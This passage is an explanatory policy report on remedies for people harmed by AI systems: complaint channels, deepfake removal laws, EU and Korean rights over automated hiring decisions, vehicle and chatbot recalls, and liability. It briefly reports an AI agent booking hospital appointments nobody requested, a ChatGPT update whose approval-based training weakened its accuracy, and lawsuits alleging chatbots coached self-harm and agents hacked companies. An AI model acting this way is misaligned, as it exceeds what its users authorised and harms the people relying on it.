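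If the attorney general finds a violation, the company gets written notice and 60 days to cure it. The attorney general can't sue if the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that can't be cured, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. The penalties go to the state. The act gives individuals no right to sue, and a company can cure a violation without paying or writing to the person who complained.

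The prohibitions are also narrow because most of them depend on intent:

- **The parent:** The act bans systems that intentionally aim to encourage self-harm or harm to others, and a mistaken dose is neither.
- **The person in the deepfake:** It bans developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of making unlawful sexual deepfakes. A general image tool has other uses.
- **The job applicant:** It bans intentional discrimination, and an unequal effect on a protected group isn't enough by itself to prove intent. The definition of "consumer" also excludes people acting in an employment context.

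All three could probably send something through the website, but the attorney general might have no violation to pursue.

A second law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, mainly regulates the government's own use of AI and took effect in September 2025. It also requires a complaint page, this time open to any "person", including someone who says an AI system unlawfully harmed their livelihood. The attorney general has to review these complaints, and the person may ask the state's technology department for an explanation. This may not help the job applicant much, because the law sets no deadline for the explanation and doesn't specify what it must contain, and the department would probably know little about a private employer's software.

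The Texas Attorney General's complaint channel appears to be operating. A June 2026 copy of the office's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* directs people with AI complaints to the Privacy form, where a parent worried about a medicine dose might not think to look. People who file get a case number by email and may never hear from the office again. The instructions also warn that complaints are open to the public under Texas law, which could deter someone from reporting a sexual image of themselves.

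The second law requires the attorney general to report to the legislature by 30 November of every even-numbered year on the complaints, their outcomes and any enforcement. The first report was due a few days ago, but no public copy seems to have appeared. No one seems to have published the number of AI complaints or of resulting demands either.

The office's known cases against AI companies don't show that the channel works. In August 2025, months before the AI act took effect, it sent demands to two developers over chatbots marketed for mental health, according to Hudson Cook's *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers for Allegedly Misleading Children*. It relied on consumer protection law then, and again in its October 2026 suit against OpenAI, described in Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

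### Companies with no local office

The Texas act applies to any company whose product Texans use, wherever the company is, but it can be hard to enforce against a small developer on another continent. The attorney general may not know where to send the demand, a foreign court may not enforce the penalty, and the company may have no money or property in Texas. The complaint instructions also ask people to have the business's full address ready, which an app's user often can't find.

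Some laws require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, a person or firm that authorities can contact in the company's place. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with an exception for some open-source models. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation, gives the AI Office information on request and cooperates with it. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires foreign AI companies above a certain size to appoint a representative if they have no address or office in the country. The relevant chapters of the Texas act contain no such requirement.

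A representative gives the regulator a contact who has a legal duty to deal with its questions, in a local language, and the company can't claim that it never received them. But under both laws, the representative's tasks mainly concern documents and safety obligations that the company owes the government. Neither law requires the representative to take complaints from the parent or answer them.

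South Korea's experience suggests that location is only part of the problem. Naver and Kakao, which are based there, were among the platforms that didn't give the media regulator the material it sought under the disinformation law. If a company faces no deadline or penalty, its representative might pass on a regulator's request and get no reply.

The duty is also least effective against the companies that are hardest to reach. A large developer that wants to keep its European customers will appoint someone, but the anonymous operator of a sexual deepfake app probably won't, and size thresholds may exempt it anyway. In that case, a regulator may have more success approaching the app store, the payment company or the platform that hosts the images, since these are more likely to have a local office and something to lose.

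### Measuring whether a channel works

Four measures would give a reasonable picture of a reporting channel, but the companies or the office that runs it could game each one.

| Measure | How someone can game it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | Send an automatic receipt within seconds | Stop the clock only when a named person accepts the case |
| Share answered | Send template replies, forward only easy reports, or classify difficult ones as duplicates or fraud | Count every report received, and have outsiders check a sample of exclusions |
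| Share with a verified change | Correct only the exact question in the report, then let the fault return in the next version | Test differently worded questions, and test again some months later |
| Share of people who obtained what they asked for | Persuade people to ask for less, or survey only those with good results | Record the request on the first form, and survey people at random |

The share of complaints answered is especially sensitive to which complaints the office leaves out. In 2025, companies returned about 302,200 complaints to the CFPB as duplicates, and the bureau excludes these from both its totals and its public database. Complaints that companies return for suspected fraud are counted in the totals but don't appear in the database. Most of these decisions may be correct, but they let a company affect whether the public sees a complaint against it.

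A verified change requires evidence from someone other than the company. The CFPB publishes the amounts that companies report paying and notes that it hasn't verified them. A portal could check a corrected chatbot answer itself, and it could ask the person in the deepfake whether the image is still online. Confirming that someone at the employer reconsidered the job application would be harder, because an employer can have a person approve the software's decision in a few seconds and call that a review.

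The last measure matters most to the people who report, but it can't be the only one. Some people will ask for more than they should get, and a company that pays everyone who complains may still leave the fault unfixed for everyone else. The measure also costs less to collect than it might seem. An office could phone 100 randomly chosen people each quarter, ask what they wanted and what they got, and estimate the share to within about ten percentage points, provided most of them answered.

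## Getting harmful content removed or an automated decision reviewed

Some people who report harm mainly want it undone. A person shown in a deepfake wants the image taken offline, and a rejected job applicant wants a human to review the application. In several countries, they can ask for this without going to court or proving that they lost money. The person in the deepfake has the stronger position, because American and Australian law sets removal deadlines measured in hours. The applicant may wait months, and most of the European rules written for AI hiring systems won't apply until December 2027.

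### Removal rules in the United States and Australia

| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The person in the image, or someone they authorise | The person in the image, or someone they authorise |
| Whom they ask | The platform | The eSafety Commissioner, who can order the platform, the hosting company or the uploader to remove the image |
| Deadline | 48 hours after a valid request | Usually 24 hours after a removal notice, but none for issuing the notice |
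| Sanction | Up to $53,088 per violation | At 2025 rates, up to A$165,000 for an individual and A$825,000 for a company |
| Appeal for the uploader | None required | Internal review, then a tribunal |

In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, in most circumstances, to publish intimate images of people without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images on request. A valid request contains a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person believes in good faith they did not consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about.

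The duty covers a wide range of services. In its guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the law firm Orrick expects enforcers to include social media, messaging, image sharing and gaming. Email and internet access providers are exempt, as are most sites that mainly publish material they have selected themselves. The image must also be explicit enough to meet the definition. A deepfake of someone in a bikini technically isn't, according to Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, although a platform may still remove it under its own rules.

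The removal duty seems to cover deepfakes, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act defines a "digital forgery" as a type of "intimate visual depiction". But a court could conclude that Congress left forgeries out. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal part of the law treats the two as separate offences, while the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. A platform might also invoke Section 230, an older law that shields websites from much of the liability for what their users post, because the new act doesn't settle which law prevails.

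The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty and considers deepfakes to be covered by it. In May the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or have no process for making them. On the complaint form, people state which platform is involved, where the image is and what happened when they asked for its removal. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform. People choose how much to reveal about themselves and can download a copy of the report.

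### Reporting forms and removal times

Most large platforms had a reporting form by the deadline. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* is based on three checks of 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May. It found some way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky appeared to require an account, which would be a serious obstacle for someone whose image is on a service they have never used.

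Submitting a form doesn't guarantee removal. Indicator reports that when researchers tested X in 2024, the platform failed to remove the deepfake nudes they flagged, but within about a day it removed the images they reported as copyright violations. So X could act quickly when it had a legal reason to, and the 48-hour duty now gives it a similar reason to remove intimate images.

Nobody seems to have published figures on whether removals have become faster since May. The act doesn't require platforms to publish any. Techdirt suggests that platforms voluntarily report how many requests they received, what share they rejected, how long removal took and how many images they later restored. The legal limit is 48 hours, but without these figures it's unclear whether the typical wait is much shorter or longer.

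The FTC began enforcement by sending warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, because the companies appeared to have no removal process. Orrick notes that the letters were not formal findings. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced the arrest of two people under the act's criminal provisions.

### The deepfake case, hour by hour

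Suppose the person in the deepfake is an adult in the United States who finds the image on a Friday evening. The act's deadline is set in hours, so the weekend counts toward it.

- **Friday, 8 pm:** The person writes down the post's web address, the account name and the time, and looks for the platform's removal form. The FTC advises platforms to put a link on the image itself and to accept requests from people without an account.
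- **Friday, 8:30 pm:** They send the request with the four required items. The platform should give them a reference number, although this is advice from the FTC and the act doesn't require it.
- **Friday, 9 pm:** They open a case with StopNCII, a free service that makes a digital fingerprint of an image. As the FTC explains, the service shares only the fingerprint, and participating platforms use it to block matching uploads. They also report the uploader to the police and the FBI.
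- **Sunday, 8:30 pm:** The 48 hours end. If the image is still online, they can complain to the FTC that evening, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises.
- **Monday onwards:** The FTC has no deadline for acting on the complaint, and the image may stay where it is.

If the platform complies, the content is removed within 48 hours, but perhaps only from that platform. Any other site has 48 hours from when it receives its own request. A cropped or altered version may not count as an identical copy, and Orrick considers it unclear how much effort a platform must make to find even identical ones. Image generators make this worse because the uploader can produce a dozen different fakes in a few minutes, and the person who asked for the removal has to find and report each one.

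### Australia's removal notices

The Australian Government's help page directs people whose intimate images have been shared without their consent to eSafety, a regulator with powers under the Online Safety Act 2021. They don't have to complain to the platform first, as they would for most other kinds of online abuse. eSafety staff check that the image is intimate, that the person didn't consent and that the case has a link to Australia. The law also covers altered images, including deepfakes.

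eSafety often begins by asking the platform informally. If that fails, or if the case is urgent, it can issue a removal notice, which normally gives the recipient 24 hours. It can address the notice to the company that hosts the site, which helps when the site's operator is anonymous. Someone who ignores a notice risks a civil penalty.

The Australian route has an extra step, so an American who writes to a cooperative platform may get a faster result. The Australian system is better when the platform doesn't cooperate, because an official can order it to remove the particular image. The FTC can punish a platform, but its complaint process has no step for ordering the removal of a particular image.

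eSafety can still do less when the person responsible is outside Australia. One man refused to obey a removal notice, arguing that he didn't live in Australia. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500 over deepfake sexual images of Australian women.

### South Korea's automated requests

In the United States and Australia, somebody usually has to find an image before anyone acts. South Korean public bodies also search for images themselves. OECD's *Seoul launches AI system to detect and report sexual exploitation videos* describes a system that Seoul introduced in May 2025. The system looks for illegal videos day and night, collects the evidence and drafts removal requests in several languages for support staff to review. Preparing a report used to take about three hours and now takes six minutes.

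South Korea's Ministry of Gender Equality and Family launched a national system in March 2026 that searches about 20,000 websites for sexual exploitation material, including deepfakes, and automatically requests its deletion. According to the OECD's *South Korea Deploys AI System for Automated Detection and Removal*, processing takes less than a minute per case.

These times cover only finding and reporting an image. A website can still take as long as before to delete it, or refuse. But one person could file about 80 reports in a working day at six minutes each, compared with two or three at three hours each. Victims also no longer have to search pornographic websites for pictures of themselves. Automation can send mistaken requests just as quickly, however, so Seoul's human review is worth keeping.

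### False claims and over-removal

Critics of fast removal mainly object that people will use it against lawful images. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual images do serious harm but calls the American law "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform has little time to check a claim. It may have to pay $53,088 for wrongly refusing a request, but the act protects it from liability for wrongly removing something in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Indicator that she worries about transgender people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech. President Trump has said he would use the law for himself.

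The act has some safeguards. Only the person in the image or their representative may request removal, and they must sign the request. A platform is protected only when it removes an image in good faith and the facts make it apparent that the image was published unlawfully. It breaks the rule only if it fails to comply "reasonably", which should allow it to reject an obviously false claim.

But as Techdirt points out, the act sets no penalty for requests made in bad faith and doesn't require platforms to let the uploader appeal. Under American copyright law, an uploader can dispute a claim, and someone who knowingly makes a false one may have to pay damages.

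We don't know how often people abuse the new law, because only the platforms see the requests. The risk of abuse is a good reason to require an appeal and published figures, but a weaker reason to extend the 48-hour deadline, because a platform can restore a lawful picture but can't undo strangers having seen a sexual deepfake. The image should stay offline during an appeal so that uploaders can't use appeals to put abuse back online. This would sometimes be unfair to the uploader. A sex worker could lose several days' income, and political satire might return only after an election.

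### The job applicant's rights in Europe

Reviewing an automated decision about a job application involves more than deleting an image from a platform, because somebody has to reconsider the application on its merits. Three rights could help an applicant who lives in the European Union, two from the AI Act and one from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

| | Complaint (AI Act, Article 85) | Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | Human review (GDPR, Article 22) |
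|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | A person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | A person significantly affected by a fully automated decision |
| Whom they ask | The market surveillance authority | The deployer, here the employer | The organisation that made the decision |
| Deadline | None | None in the act | One month, or three for complex requests |
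| Sanction | Fines for many breaches of the act | Left to national law | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Next step | None in the act | A complaint to the authority, or national courts | The data protection authority, or a court |

Since 2 August 2026, people have been able to complain under the AI Act to a market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. The complaint must allege a breach of a rule that already applies, and most of the rules for hiring software don't yet. One exception is the ban on systems that infer people's emotions at work, which has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's guidance extends this ban to recruitment, so an applicant could complain now if software rated how nervous they looked in a video interview.

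The right to an explanation would suit the applicant better. The employer would have to explain what part the AI system played in the decision and the main reasons for the outcome. But the right covers only decisions based on listed types of high-risk system. The decision must also seriously affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer doesn't have to reconsider the decision, even after explaining it fully.

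Article 86's starting date is as unclear as the one for incident reports on high-risk systems. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but an employer can argue that the postponement covers it too and that no explanation is owed before December 2027. The employer's duty to tell applicants that it used a high-risk system also starts in December 2027, so until then many applicants won't know that they have anything to ask about.

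### The applicant's request under privacy law

The applicant should start with the GDPR, which already applies. They can send the employer one letter asking whether software made the decision alone and how it reached the result, and requesting that a person review the application. The employer normally has a month to reply.

If the employer replies that software alone rejected the application, the applicant is in a fairly strong position. The GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects, and its preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the employer relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can still give their side, contest the result and have a person intervene.

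The employer is more likely to reply that a recruiter made the final decision. That may be true, or the recruiter may have approved a list of rejections without opening any of the applications. European regulators don't count such token approval as human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A software vendor's score for a job applicant could qualify for the same reason, although the applicant would need evidence of how the employer used it.

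Companies also can't answer with a formula that nobody understands. In 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It said people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

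An applicant who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to the data protection authority for free. The authority can order the employer to comply with the request. It must report on progress or the outcome within three months, and the applicant can go to court if it doesn't. By then, four months may have passed since the first letter, and the employer has probably filled the job. If the complaint succeeds, the applicant gets a proper review but may be rejected again. An employer that put a review link in its rejection email could settle many of these cases while the job was still open.

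### Affected persons in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers the applicant in principle. It defines an affected person as someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights are or could be significantly affected by an AI product or service. Unlike the media regulator's proposed law, the act doesn't require that person to be a user of the product or service. One of its general principles is that affected persons should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible.

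The act offers little help if the employer refuses. Its articles on trustworthy AI, as published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), mainly set out duties for businesses and tasks for the government, and none is devoted to complaints or remedies for affected persons. The ministry can investigate and impose fines, but it has promised companies a grace period of at least a year from January 2026. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) listed inadequate rights and remedies for affected persons among the act's main problems. The activist Lee Ji-eun made much the same criticism a year later.

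As in Europe, the country's privacy law is more useful here. Under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, people can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation. The organisation must then stop applying the decision, have a person redo it, or explain it, unless it has a good reason not to. People who consented to automated processing lose the right to refuse, but they can still ask for an explanation.

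The privacy law excludes decisions in which a government agency uses a fully automated system to exercise its official powers and has no discretion. Chang and colleagues found only one law that provided for such decisions by late 2024, and it concerned food imports. Someone rejected by a public institution's hiring software can therefore probably use the privacy law. For online government services, official guidelines only tell agencies to "strive" to guarantee the rights to refuse, object and get an explanation.

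In both Europe and South Korea, an employer can avoid much of the privacy law by having a person make the final decision. This helps applicants if the person reads the application. If the person only clicks "approve", a European applicant can cite the SCHUFA ruling, but a South Korean applicant would have to persuade the regulator that the decision was still fully automated.

### Enforcement that doesn't help the complainant

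A complaint can help a regulator enforce the law without helping the person who filed it. The FTC tells people that only platforms can remove images and that reports help it hold platforms accountable. If the FTC wins a case, the civil penalty goes to the government. The removal part of the act doesn't give the person in the deepfake a right to sue the platform. They might receive money if somebody identifies the uploader and prosecutors win a conviction, because the court must then order restitution. In the 2025 Australian case, the women didn't receive the A$343,500 penalty.

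A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that an agency with few staff can help more people by forcing a large platform to fix its removal process than by pursuing one image at a time. Similarly, a market surveillance authority that finds a fault in hiring software used by hundreds of employers may order the vendor to correct the software for future applicants, while the person whose complaint revealed the fault stays rejected.

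An authority can both order a remedy for one person and seek or impose a penalty if the law gives it the power. eSafety can order the removal of one image and seek a penalty, and a European data protection authority can fine an employer and order it to answer one applicant. Giving the FTC the power to order removal would help most when a platform ignores the 48-hour deadline.

Until an agency has such a power, its form should say before the first question that the agency can't provide the remedy, and link to the place where people can get it. Otherwise, someone who finds a deepfake might complain to the FTC and wait for it to act. The platform's 48-hour deadline would not have started, because nobody had sent the platform a request.

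## Getting a product fixed or a loss compensated

Some harms can be corrected individually, for example by deleting a deepfake or reconsidering a job application, but a chatbot that gives wrong doses of fever medicine may keep doing so until its developer repairs it. If a child has already fallen ill, the family may also want compensation. Under American vehicle safety law, a regulator can get a defect repaired free for every owner, but anyone injured has to claim compensation separately. AI products have no equally established recall process, and injured users may struggle to prove what went wrong.

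### From a driver's complaint to a free repair

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for owners, and NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* describe how a complaint can lead to a repair:

1. **Complaint:** An owner reports a problem online, by telephone or by post. NHTSA publishes the report without the owner's name.
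2. **Screening:** Staff read every report. They compare the number of complaints and the severity of the outcomes with how many such vehicles are on the road and for how long.
3. **Investigation:** NHTSA gets the manufacturer's records of complaints, crashes, injuries and warranty claims, and may run its own tests. It aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and a fuller engineering analysis within 18.
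4. **Recall:** If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it asks the manufacturer for a recall and can order one. The manufacturer can challenge the order in court, where NHTSA has to prove the defect.
5. **Notice:** The manufacturer writes to all registered owners, explaining the risk and how to get the repair.
6. **Free repair:** The manufacturer repairs or replaces the vehicle or refunds its price, less depreciation. Vehicles more than 15 years old don't qualify.
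7. **Follow-up:** NHTSA monitors how many vehicles the manufacturer has repaired, and can investigate whether the repair works.

No fixed number of complaints triggers an NHTSA investigation, and the agency doesn't call back everyone who complains. A safety defect has to pose an unreasonable risk and potentially affect a group of vehicles of the same design, so a broken radio doesn't count.

Owners' complaints sometimes lead to a repair. Reports of heavy steering in Teslas led to an investigation, then to a recall of about 376,000 cars in early 2025 and a software fix (Quartz, 2026). NHTSA closed the case in June 2026. But owners can also wait years and get nothing. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that Teslas braked for no reason. It closed the case in July 2026 without requiring any action, having found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022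 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That may have been the right decision, but it took more than four years instead of eight months.

Manufacturers start most recalls without pressure from the regulator. In 2024, NHTSA influenced only 44 of 1,073 recalls, though these covered about a fifth of the recalled vehicles and equipment (NHTSA, 2025).

Many owners never get the repair. The average completion rate was about 69% for vehicles recalled in 2023 and about 20% for child seats. NHTSA attributes the gap mainly to vehicle registration, which lets manufacturers find car owners. Few buyers of other products leave their addresses.

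### The Tesla Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. NHTSA investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive, and the case went through every step from investigation to follow-up.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 June 2022 | NHTSA begins an engineering analysis |
| 12 December 2023 | Tesla files a recall covering 2,031,220 vehicles |
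| 10 February 2024 | Tesla begins notifying owners |
| First quarter of 2024 | Tesla reports that 89.7% of the vehicles have the fix |
| 25 April 2024 | NHTSA closes the investigation and opens an inquiry into the fix |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Tesla reports that 98.8% have the fix |

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Investigators had enough data on 109 crashes to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, and in 59 of these it was at least five seconds. They concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not adequately keep drivers' attention on the road.

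The public supplied little of this evidence. The closing record, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), lists only 12 numbered reports, apparently from the agency's own complaint files. Investigators relied much more on video, data logs and the crash reports that manufacturers must file. A regulator that received complaints but could not demand logs would probably have missed the pattern.

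Tesla changed Autopilot's controls and warnings through a software update, which reached far more cars than an average recall. But NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that drivers had to turn on part of the fix and could easily turn it off. Tesla had also made other updates, outside the recall, that seemed to address the same concerns. When NHTSA tested cars with the camera obscured, it found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

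The 20 crashes don't prove that the fix failed, because nobody can calculate a crash rate from them without knowing how far people drove with Autopilot on. Tesla's own data wouldn't fully settle the question either, because the crashes the company learns of automatically are mostly those that set off airbags or similar devices. Only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve airbags.

The 98.8% in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) therefore measures delivery of the update, and is little evidence of whether drivers now pay attention. NHTSA aims to finish such inquiries within eight months, but after more than 31 months it doesn't seem to have published a conclusion.

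### When the repair is a software update

Manufacturers can now repair many cars through remote software updates, without a garage visit. In 2024, recalls with remote fixes covered about 6.8 million vehicles, nearly a quarter of all those recalled. The manufacturer must still file a recall and fix a software fault for free if it poses an unreasonable safety risk, as NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* explains.

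A company can finish a software repair before it files the recall. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, did this after a software release from August 2025 caused some of its cars to stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA asked the company whether it planned to file a recall for its fix.

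Waymo filed a recall report on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. It owned all of them, so it had no other owners to notify. The filing was still useful to outsiders because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the cause, the dates and a description of the change, which they would not have learned from a silent update.

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. In Austin, the school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car there stopped for a school bus, and its system prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles, without a crash. This account comes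 from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator.

A person made the January error, so even a perfect test of the repaired software wouldn't have caught it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman asks how anyone can be confident that a company's next fix will work. At the least, someone outside the company should test the whole service, including the people who help run it.

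Waymo dealt with another fault more cautiously. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed but didn't stop. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while still working on a final repair, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A chatbot developer could similarly block answers about children's doses within hours and take longer to correct the model.

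### What recalling a chatbot could mean

A chatbot on a company's servers doesn't need a trip to the garage either, but "recall" could mean several different things.

| Action | In the fever medicine case | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The developer takes the faulty version offline or restores an earlier one | See whether the app, or other companies' products, still offer it |
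| Disabled feature | The chatbot stops calculating children's doses and shows official guidance | Ask for a dose in many different ways |
| Patch | The developer corrects the answers | Put the same questions to the old and new versions, and repeat the test after later updates |
| Notice to past users | People who asked about children's medicine receive a correction | Ask how many people the company contacted, and survey those who reported the fault |

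OpenAI has already done something close to a recall. According to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, it withdrew a ChatGPT update four days after releasing it. OpenAI found that training on users' approval had weakened the controls that kept the model accurate. The withdrawal was much faster than most car recalls, but withdrawing a version doesn't correct advice that people have already taken. For example, a parent may have already written the wrong dose on a medicine packet.

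Past users therefore need a notice, and the child seat figures suggest that a company will struggle to reach people whose contact details it doesn't have. If people have accounts, the company would still have to search their private conversations for questions about medicine, which some would dislike. It could reduce the intrusion by having software add a correction to the affected conversations without any employee reading them.

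Developers can take all four steps voluntarily, but it is less clear who could force them to. No American agency seems to have the power over chatbots that NHTSA has over cars. A state attorney general can ask a court to order changes, which might include a patch or a disabled feature and, in an extreme case, perhaps a withdrawal or a notice. In the EU, the AI Office or a national market surveillance authority would probably have to issue such orders. Either would first need to find a breach of the law, and a single wrong dose may not be one. South Korea's media regulator can ask a company to improve its chatbot, but companies have ignored most of its requests.

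Outsiders could check a patch with a fairly small test. If testers ask 300 varied questions about children's doses and get no wrong answers, the error rate for that kind of question is probably below 1%. This doesn't prove the patch is safe, since 100,000 such questions a month could still produce up to 1,000 wrong doses. The tests also need to include long conversations, because a chatbot may answer a question correctly on its own but get it wrong after twenty messages. Testers can compare the patched version with the old one only if the company keeps the old one available to them, so a regulator should ask for this before the company replaces it.

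Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The developer can stop offering the file, publish a corrected version and warn known users, and websites that host copies can delete them. But the old model will still run on any computer that has it, and the computer's owner may never hear of the warning. A regulator would do better to find the businesses that have built the model into products for the public, since they can replace it in their own apps. There is also good reason to test downloadable models more thoroughly before release, because they can't be recalled afterwards.

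### Proving that an AI system caused a loss

A recall doesn't compensate people for injuries. NHTSA tells owners that recall remedies are in addition to any other legal claim, and that they should ask a lawyer about compensation.

A claimant generally has to show that they suffered a loss and that a defect or careless conduct caused it. The parent might have to prove that the chatbot gave the wrong dose, that the child took it, and that it made the child ill. Since the child already had a fever, the company could blame the original illness. It could also argue that the parent should have followed the instructions on the packet.

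The cause of harm can be hard to establish even with good records, so some people who blame an AI system will be wrong, and others will be right but unable to prove it. The Autopilot investigators reviewed 956 crashes and classed 131 as indeterminate. They attributed another 165 to other vehicles, and in 81 crashes, Autopilot was either unrelated or not fully engaged.

A chatbot user starts with less evidence than a crash investigator, often only a screenshot. By the time anyone asks about the model, the developer may have replaced it and deleted the logs. Several companies may also share responsibility, and each can blame the others. One may have built the model, another the app, and a third the search tool that retrieved a bad web page.

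### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should help with some of these problems. It covers software and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Product liability law lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product that harmed them. The revised directive adds rules on disclosing evidence and on presumptions, which matter most when the company understands the product far better than the claimant does.

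Disclosure means a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The parent could ask for the conversation log, the version of the model and the company's own tests of medical answers. A presumption means the court accepts a point, such as a defect, unless the company disproves it. A presumption could help if the logs are missing or too technical for a family to interpret, but the family could still lose because the company may have convincing evidence of its own.

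The starting date may cause disputes. If a chatbot was on the market before 9 December and gives a wrong dose in January after several updates, the parties might disagree about whether it is still the same product. Each member state has to put the directive into its own law, so the details of a claim may differ between countries. No court has yet decided a case under the new rules.

### South Korea's "AI for All" terms

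South Korea may give users of one group of chatbots a simpler route. The government's "AI for All" (모두의 AI) programme pays for computing power and other costs so that everyone in the country can use AI easily. Consortia led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT are due to launch their services this month.

In October 2026 Kim Jang-kyom, an opposition member of parliament, asked who would be responsible if a chatbot gave someone wrong advice about claiming the basic pension. He said the answer was unclear because each service involves several companies and models. The science ministry replied in writing that it wanted to make harm easier to prove and remedies faster. iNews24's *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진* (2026) reports that the ministry plans to negotiate terms of service under which the companies would take reports of harm, investigate them and handle compensation. The ministry is also considering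 letting users see or obtain the records they need to prove harm.

Access to records may be the most useful part. A person misled about a pension could show exactly what they asked and what the chatbot answered, without relying on a screenshot. The record should also include the name of the model that produced the answer, or the companies could still argue about whose fault it was.

The plan's main weakness is that the companies would investigate claims against themselves, and no independent appeal has been reported. Many cases could end with only an explanation, as with American financial complaints. Terms of service also mainly protect the user who accepts them. Kim Jang-kyom wants the law to guarantee access to records and said he would consider changing it.

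The issue will become more pressing in 2027, when the government hopes to add agents that can book train tickets. *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비* (이, 2026) reports that another Korean agent, Pickle, phoned hospitals to make appointments nobody had asked for. The head of the agency running AI for All said the original plan gave little weight to problems with agents. A hospital that loses an appointment slot to an unwanted booking has not accepted any terms of service, so it would need another basis for a claim.

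### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. According to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others. They also say that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing and that its agents hacked other companies.

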